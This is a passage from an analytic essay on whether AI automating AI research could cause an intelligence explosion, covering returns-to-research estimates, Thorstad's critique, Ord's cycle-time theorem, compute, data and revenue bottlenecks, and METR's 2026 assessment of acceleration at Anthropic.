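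Some papers use the letter r for the exponent, and others use it for the returns to research, λ/β. Progress accelerates when either number is above 1, but their values otherwise differ. In the examples above, exponents of 1.3 and 0.7 correspond to returns of 2 and 0.67.

More compute raises k but does not change r. With λ at 0.6, doubling H would bring the singularity in the r = 1.3 example forward from 64 months to 42. In the r = 0.7 example, it would shorten every doubling by a third, but each would still take longer than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction using a different model. Extra compute, money or staff can produce fast progress without making the feedback strong enough to sustain itself, so a steep capability graph does not show that AI is driving its own improvement.

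The derivation simplifies a good deal. A has to measure how little compute a model needs to run, but most measurements of algorithmic efficiency concern training, so the derivation assumes that both kinds of efficiency improve at about the same rate. It also holds the quality of each AI researcher constant. Ord points out in a Forethought paper that the derivation therefore describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence, and regards it as something like a lower bound because the AI systems could also look for ways to become more intelligent.

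The model also assumes that no people are left in the research process. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and add up two feedback effects. The direct effect of existing technology on further discovery is 1 − β, as before. The other effect is a loop through capability, C. Its strength is the percentage by which a one percent rise in A raises C, multiplied by the percentage by which a one percent rise in C raises research output. If the two effects add up to more than 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. With β at 0.9, for example, the direct effect is 0.1, so the loop has to contribute more than 0.9. The loop is weak if AI helps with only a small part of the work.

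None of these quantities has to stay constant. If r is 1.3 for the first five doublings and then drops to 0.7, the doubling time falls from 12 months to about 5 and climbs back to 12 over the next five doublings. Efficiency then grows a thousandfold in just under seven years, compared with ten years if the doubling time had stayed at 12 months. Such a spurt would matter a great deal, even if it didn't become a runaway process.

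Feedback can also run through several companies. *Recursive Criticality* defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It is above 1 when a gain in capability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. Two companies might each have a number of 0.6. If each gain at one company also produces a gain half as large at the other, through published papers or shared tools, the number for the pair is 1.1. The industry could then accelerate even though neither company could alone.

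### What the returns have been

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month to show when self-improvement speeds up. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, all the doublings together take eight months. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

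In most fields that economists have studied, each advance needs more research than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that in many fields the number rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Clancy's review for the OECD, which has the same title, reports considerable agreement that, measured this way, constant research effort does not produce constant progress.

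The interpretation is less settled. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity growth in agriculture and most other sectors, but deny that this shows researchers have become less productive. They doubt that anyone can confidently conclude from such models that ideas are getting harder to find.

Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, their finding shows only that β is positive, while an explosion depends on whether β is larger than λ. The same distinction explains why two results that seem to conflict are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the historical feedback from technology to further discovery is below 1, in software as well as in older industries. Eth and Davidson report returns to AI research that are probably above 1. The first figure is 1 − β, which leaves out any contribution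 from AI researchers. The second is λ/β, which indicates what would happen if AI did all the research.

The simplest way to estimate returns is to divide the growth rate of output by that of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this method good enough for rough estimates and develop statistical models that also allow for noise and sudden jumps. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates from such work by the research group Epoch AI and added figures for computer hardware from an earlier report by Davidson.

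| Field | Estimated returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 percent range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles of the "satisfiability" type | 3.5 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computer hardware over a longer period | about 7 |

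Eth and Davidson gave image recognition the most weight among the software fields because it is the closest to leading AI. They then raised the estimate to a range of 1 to 4 to account for improvements that developers make after the main training run and for new abilities that efficiency measurements miss, each of which might raise it by up to a factor of two. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress came while researchers' compute was growing quickly, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth.

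The final range runs from self-improvement that clearly dies away to self-improvement that speeds up strongly, and the adjustments that produced it are mostly judgement calls. A later post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reports estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. It attributes much of the uncertainty to poor data on research effort and results.

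For language models, the estimated returns to research depend heavily on how research effort is measured. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. If effort means the number of researchers, and that doubled every two years, returns were about 2.7, which points to an explosion. If it means the compute used for experiments, and that doubled every six months, returns were about 0.67, which points to a fizzle. Both doubling times for effort are illustrative.

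Erdil and colleagues describe several other problems. In a young field, a narrow count of researchers grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. Researchers cannot observe efficiency directly, and a new method may save a lot of compute in large models but little in small ones. Progress can also come in jumps. The chess program Stockfish improved fairly smoothly for years, then jumped in strength in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. The most awkward problem is that often no measure of research effort predicts progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. Nobody believes that assumption, so the data are often too weak to test the model that people use them to calibrate.

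### Thorstad's objection

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the hypothesis's assumption about growth. It sets aside two objections that many critics raise, that general intelligence is a confused idea and that machines will not reach human level soon. The hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow exponentially or faster until machines exceed people by roughly as much as people exceed mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold gain just before 18 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis needs very strong evidence because it claims so much, and that its defenders have not supplied that evidence.

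Much of the case rests on ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI would not restore the early rate, because the remaining problems are harder.

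Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that energy and the laws of physics limit hardware, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. Rapid growth also tends to end. In 1960 researchers fitted a hyperbola to historical world population figures and found that, if the trend continued, population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

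Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had noted that Alan Turing was only fairly slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It could be correct without being evidence about the hundredth round of improvement.

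The obvious reply to the fishing argument is that the growth models already include diminishing returns. A positive β represents them, and an explosion is still possible as long as λ is larger than β. Thorstad acknowledges that many proponents model diminishing returns, and presents them as one reason for doubt among several.

One of Thorstad's main examples supports the other side. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, although research productivity fell eighteen-fold. They must therefore have increased research effort about eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count. That is well above the threshold of one and close to the figure for graphics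 chips in the table. Returns can be high enough for an explosion even when research productivity falls steeply, if the technology improves enormously over the same period.

That calculation means that examples of falling research productivity cannot settle the question without a figure for how much the technology improved. It doesn't show that chip design alone could have driven runaway improvement, since the industry also needed ever more expensive factories. It also doesn't answer Thorstad's objection that a machine with a million times as many transistors is not a million times as intelligent.

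*Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 reply co-written by Tom Davidson, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one that Thorstad attacks. It argues that the weak version would be nearly as worrying for AI safety, and it presents empirical evidence and a new mathematical model for the strong version. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the critics, concedes more, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable. But it finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

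Thorstad's point about sustained growth holds despite these replies. The estimates of returns come from limited periods of history, and a singularity would require high returns over a far longer series of improvements. Eth and Davidson agree that returns must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can support. They argue that this limit is probably well above the level of the first AI systems able to automate research. Training those systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which suggests that the software could become much more efficient. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration after full automation, but it gives little indication of how long that would last.

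### Cycle time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so each small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up research. In practice, a better training method can speed up research only after someone has used it to train a model that does the research. Ord shows that this delay, however short, changes the conditions for a singularity.

If the gains in the earlier r = 1.3 example arrive in three-month steps, growth still accelerates but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Each step adds three months of progress at the speed set by the efficiency at its start. After 63 months, the gain is about 330-fold, compared with about 1.4 million-fold under the continuous equation, which reaches infinity less than a month later. By the end of the sixth year, the gain with three-month steps is about 3,000-fold.

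A singularity therefore requires cycles that shrink towards zero. Solomonoff's model, from 1985, shows how they might. Computing speed had been doubling every couple of years, thanks to the work of human engineers. Suppose that AI systems running on those computers take over the work. Each time computing speed doubles, the AI engineers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the series is

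2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and the singularity comes at the end of the fourth year. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed of the machines does not have to grow exponentially for this to work. If the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as those of the first generation, the cycles take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 of a year and so on, and add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

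Ord's theorem covers every process of this kind. A singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time;
- the gains from all the cycles add up to infinity.

Meeting one condition easily does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, each cycle multiplies A by 2^A, but the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. They shrink slightly too slowly for the total time to be finite, so there is no singularity. In the second, the gain from cycle n is only 1/n, but the cycles shrink a little faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the process does reach a singularity.

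These cases show that the theorem is a poor guide to speed. Starting from an A of 1, the process without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number in about two years. The process with a singularity takes about 101 years to get there, and after half that time A has risen by only about 69. The theorem concerns the infinite long run, but a process can outgrow anything physically possible long before then.

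In continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. If the rate of improvement is A × log A, for example, growth is double-exponential, but A stays finite on every date. Continuous models produce this kind of growth only under a narrow range of assumptions, but it is the normal result of accelerating progress when improvement cycles take time. A quantity that grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, and ten percentage points more each month after that would multiply about 310 times in the first year, but it would never become infinite. A rising growth rate is therefore not evidence that a singularity is approaching.

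### Floors and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. They depend on the kind of improvement. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better main training run takes months, and rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds. But rewriting that program changes only a small part of the system, and the gains soon run out if nothing else improves.

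Eth and Davidson see long training runs as less of an obstacle. They suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. They argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero, so slow training would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

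Ord's theorem shows that it is not enough for each run to be somewhat shorter than the last. Runs of 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 months get shorter but will never fall below one month if the pattern continues. Cutting the run length by two-thirds each time would work in principle but is very demanding. Four rounds would cut a 60-day run to about 18 hours and, at a 30-fold efficiency gain per round, would require efficiency to rise about 800,000-fold.

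Growth continues even if cycles have a minimum length. It becomes linear if every cycle adds the same amount to A, and exponential, possibly at a very high rate, if every cycle multiplies A by the same factor. Suppose each cycle raises A by half, the first cycle takes a year, and each later cycle is 10 percent shorter than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many cycles would fit into ten years. If no cycle can take less than a month, cycles stop getting shorter after a little more than nine years. From then on, A grows about 130-fold every year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first year.

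In *Recursive Criticality*, delay limits growth in a similar way. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to lead to better research, the extra capability from that gain can double no faster than about every ten months, however much research the AI systems do. Faster growth would require a shorter delay or stronger feedback.

A ceiling on capability, by contrast, does end the growth. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments and could not predict everything. Silicon chips may have a limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks may have one far below what some other method could achieve. Training data may lack the information that certain skills require, or the process may stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. An explosion could end well short of the near-omniscient machine that some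 discussions assume, and two explosions could end at different levels.

Putting the minimum cycle time and the ceiling together, Ord sketches four phases that an explosion might go through:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, cycle times fall, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Cycle times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace.
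4. Capability approaches its ceiling, and growth levels off.

In this sketch, the acceleration happens only during the transition from human speed to machine speed. A model with a singularity might fit that transition very well and then fail afterwards. Ord also agrees with Thorstad that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will run away, because strong growth later can make up for weak growth now, and weak growth later can offset strong growth now. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their cycle times, since the possibility of runaway growth depends heavily on them.

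### Fast progress without a singularity

Progress can be dangerously fast even if it is steady or slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software efficiency doubles in one month when full automation arrives, and returns to research are 0.7. Ignoring crowding, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so progress fizzles out. Even so, software efficiency grows roughly 30-fold in the first five doublings, which take about 300 days. They guess that this is comparable to a year of progress at the 2025 pace from all sources, including more and better chips. But the systems being improved could already do the work of AI researchers.

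Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because the world would get a decade of human-pace progress every year. Safety research, company decisions and society's response might not speed up with it. In the example from the start of this section, the fizzling process with r at 0.7 takes 30 years to reach a thousandfold gain. At ten times the speed it takes three years, which is less than the 4.7 years that the process heading for a singularity, with r at 1.3, takes at its original speed.

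## What AI research needs besides AI workers

The growth equation in the previous section counts only labour as research effort, but AI research also needs data, compute for experiments and training, and judgement about which questions to pursue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science, where researchers can make progress through reasoning or simulation, more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research combines both kinds of work. A researcher can write new training code in an afternoon but may then need thousands of chips to test it.

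Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. In a bakery, machines can replace some of the bakers, but extra bakers can't make up for a lack of flour. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. If chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, companies use about σ percent more chips per worker. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

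Suppose labour and compute matter equally at first, and the number of AI workers then rises while the number of chips stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the workers | Research effort with unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit that no number of extra workers can break.

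### The arithmetic of partial automation

A similar limit applies when AI can do only some of the tasks. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 80 of them go to work that AI can do. If AI does that work instantly and the rest is unchanged, the project takes 20 days, so it goes five times as fast. If AI does the work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 28 days and goes only 3.6 times as fast. If AI takes over a fraction α (alpha) of the work, the project can go at most 1/(1 − α) times as fast. This limit is 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so automating the last few tasks raises it greatly.

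Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for researchers who lean more heavily on the tasks that AI does cheaply. The limit becomes

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures substitution between tasks. At 0 the formula gives the same fivefold limit for 80 percent automation. At 0.61, a value from an earlier economic model of AI, the limit is about 62.

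In this model, an explosion can happen without full automation, but the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough, and AI workers have to become more efficient fast enough to fill the tasks they take over. If only the first happens, a fixed stock of chips is spread more thinly over more tasks. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit 11-fold. The same doubling makes AI workers about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything under 2 would mean a slowdown. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion.

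The estimate for the human-only share is the less reliable of the two. Tadepalli derives it from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, assuming that an AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. But choosing a research question may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for an AI than a week of programming. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

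### Compute for experiments

Companies spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, AI-made training data, and models that the companies never released. Spending on this other work somewhat overstates how much computation it involved, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

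Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether more or better researchers could have replaced some of those experiments. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

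The first version of the analysis counts raw compute and estimates σ at 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. The second counts how many experiments near the size of a leading model the company could run, and estimates σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, so adding labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

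The two versions disagree because they price the same purchases differently. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more that its share of their spending rose, as happens when buyers can easily swap one thing for another. But leading models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying, and experiments took a growing share of spending, as happens when buyers can't do without something.

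Whether software alone could drive an explosion depends on whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, the condition from the previous section still applies and λ has to exceed β. If they are complements, extra AI workers eventually stop helping, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant team of people could set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In the borderline case, where σ is 1, λ times labour's share of research effort has to exceed β. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.3 and labour contributing half, the two are equal.

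Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that research compute cost about nine times as much as training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would bias both if the true ratio changed. The second version would be affected most, because assuming a fixed ratio makes its number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and another method lowered its σ to 0.89, just below the threshold.

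The usual reply is that AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and predict from them how a large run would turn out. If results carry over from runs a thousandth of the full size, a company can do a thousand times as many with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version and find that a fixed ratio between small and full-size runs doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It makes research faster, but for research to keep accelerating this way, AI researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from runs that are a smaller and smaller fraction of the full size.

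Better algorithms don't remove the problem either, if the important experiments are always close to the size of the leading model. An efficiency gain makes the experiments and the final run more powerful in the same proportion, so the same chips can still run only the same number of near-frontier tests. AI workers also use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI announcement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. As a direct test, they suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and seeing how much each team achieves. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

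### Gains that appear only at large scale

Training compute matters for another reason. By an earlier estimate, language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain. They replaced individual components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

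They then trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The advantage of a 2022 recipe for balancing model size against the amount of training data also grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of leading models in 2023, they got a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The Transformer and the 2022 recipe accounted for 10.4 of those doublings.

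The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so small errors in the measured trends grow large when extrapolated to 2023 scale. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. But the finding that the Transformer's advantage widens doesn't depend on the extrapolation, and it means that part of what looks like steady invention came from applying a few inventions to ever more chips.

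This also affects the estimates of returns to research, which attribute the whole gain to researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve the returns, so the figure for image recognition, for example, would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. Forethought generally expects an explosion, but accepts that this effect "could very plausibly block" one driven by software.

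Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company has more chips. A shortage of chips could also hide good ideas, since an algorithm that pays off only in large runs may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test.

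However, developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of it, as university researchers already do. Nobody has measured how fast that kind of progress could be. A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most about 50 percent a year, but the best-funded researchers had little reason to focus on small runs during that time.

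### Data

Training needs data as well as chips. Better data may explain some of the gains that researchers attribute to better algorithms, and Epoch AI thinks it could explain most software progress. More efficient training gets the same capability from less compute and less data, so an intelligence explosion driven by efficiency would not need ever more data, though the most obvious worry is that companies will run out of text.

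Improving the quality of data is harder. Companies now rely on human skill to do it: they filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations, and build exercises from software that people wrote. Once AI systems are better researchers than any person, they will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks they could, by spending a long time on each example or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. AlphaZero has already generated training material above human level, in games where the rules determine the score.

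New inventions would also be harder for models to learn. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and its successor won't learn much from a handful of AI-written papers, because present-day models need many varied examples. The AI would have to write those examples too, which takes compute.

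Forethought argues that these requirements slow every step by about the same proportion, so they delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Doublings that would have taken 12, 9.7 and 7.9 months might take 18, 14.6 and 11.9, and each is still shorter than the last. The argument depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. If the slowdown factor, 1.5 in this example, grew by 25 percent with each doubling, the doublings would no longer get shorter. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant factor, but no measurements.

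### Choosing what to work on

Human judgement could become the scarce input if AI systems are good at carrying out research but bad at choosing what to research. Researchers call the ability to choose well "taste". Forethought points out that there is plenty of training data for programming but much less for good research taste. People rarely write down the ideas they quickly reject.

The evidence on judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its models' research decisions beat those of human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. They also describe a test by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People working on the same problem cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply,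 but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it is consistent with AI workers finding the easy improvements quickly and gaining little when more money is spent on the same search.

People also check results and decide what goes into the next model. *Recursive Criticality* accounts for this by multiplying its reproduction number by the fraction of potential gains that pass evaluation and reach a successor. If the number is 2 when every gain gets through, it is 0.8 when only 40 percent do. The fraction can fall as AI systems produce more, because reviewers have more to read. It can also stay high with many people involved, if they review results quickly enough that the work doesn't have to wait for them.

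### Growth spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking is cheap, as it is when engineers make a program run faster. If training consists of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, overall efficiency A follows from the efficiencies of the two processes:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, with 90 going to a process that AI can improve and 10 to one that it can't. AI repeatedly halves the compute needed for the improvable process, and each halving takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

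| Length of step, in months | Cost of the improving process afterwards | Total cost afterwards | A afterwards | Pace of overall progress during the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45 | 55 | 1.8 | 1.8-fold a year |
| 8 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 2.2-fold a year |
| 5.3 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 2.6-fold a year |
| 3.6 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 2.8-fold a year |
| 2.4 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 2.7-fold a year |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 2.4-fold a year |

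For more than two years, overall progress looks like the start of an explosion. Then the 10 units that AI cannot reduce make up most of the total, and overall progress slows even though the improving process speeds up faster than ever. The steps add up to three years, at which point A₂ would be infinite, a singularity in the mathematical sense, while overall efficiency would be 10.

A spurt can also end because a process has little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can get only twice as fast. For the acceleration to last, AI has to start improving the process that now dominates. That may well happen, and progress could then come in spurts with slower periods between them. Overall speed during a spurt is a poor guide to what will follow, so Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report which kinds of algorithm AI is improving most.

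### Chips and electricity

Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.3-fold a year for growth in total AI computing capacity, which means it doubles every seven months. A more recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, is lower, at 2.6-fold over a year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same period. The world could therefore run many more AI workers, but had only a little more than half as much raw compute for each as a year earlier. If workers and experiments are complements, the slower growth in raw compute matters more.

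The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. The five largest developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A group with 40 percent could increase its share at most 2.5-fold, at which point it would have all the chips. Training runs have also lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the longest will reach that limit around 2027. Companies would then need to use more chips at once to keep up the same growth.

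AI companies were already short of compute in 2026. OpenAI closed its video model Sora partly to free up compute, Tech Brew (2026) reported in April, and Anthropic limited use during busy weekday hours. Companies have to divide the same chips between research and paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers.

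Chips also need buildings and electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces, costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Cunningham and colleagues name power and local politics as possible limits on growth. They cite a report in The Economist that opposition from residents ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. That is small compared with worldwide AI investment of nearly $1 trillion a year. Local opposition would matter more if it spread, because a company can't replace a missing site or power line by buying more software.

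### Revenue that buys more chips

AI progress may increase the supply of compute. Better models earn more, the earnings pay for more chips, and the chips help to build better models. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a general theory of such loops from *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In this theory, several loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together.

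Applied to AI, the theory adds up the contributions of three feedback loops. In the software loop, more capable models improve algorithms. In the training loop, revenue from more capable models buys training compute and data. In the research-compute loop, that revenue buys compute for experiments and AI workers. If a 1 percent rise in capability brings in 2 percent more revenue, and 1 percent more training compute and data raises capability by 0.2 percent, the training loop contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the software loop contributes 0.5 and the research-compute loop 0.2, the total is 1.1. Progress then accelerates because the total is above the threshold of 1, even though each loop alone is below it.

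This loop partly answers the bottleneck objection, because a chip shortage is less of a barrier if progress pays for more chips. But it is slower than the software loop, since somebody has to build the factories, data centres and power supply. Acceleration that depends on buying chips would also stop if chip production stopped growing, so it isn't the self-sustaining kind that the Singularity story requires.

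AI companies are rapidly increasing their spending on compute. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and reports that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of this money comes from investors who expect future revenue, so the self-improvement loop currently depends partly on forecasts. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June 2026 it found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of the year.

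The loop could keep its pace only if revenue kept growing as fast. Epoch AI describes a natural expectation that growth will slow from three- or fourfold a year to twofold, then to 50 percent, then to 20 or 30 percent, as it has at other large companies. The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. If worldwide AI investment tripled every year from $1 trillion, it would reach $27 trillion after three years and $81 trillion after four, while the world economy now produces a little over $100 trillion a year. Well before that point, investment could keep tripling only if AI had also made the rest of the economy grow far faster.

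## How much AI has sped up AI research

Nobody knows in advance how strong these bottlenecks and feedback loops are, so it matters what has happened at the companies since AI took over much of their research work. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks estimating how much faster the company's models were improving and how much of the gain came from AI.

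### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

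The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and METR learned when most employees got access to them. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that those dates are useful because a model can already be helping to build its successor while outsiders still see only the previous generation. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion.

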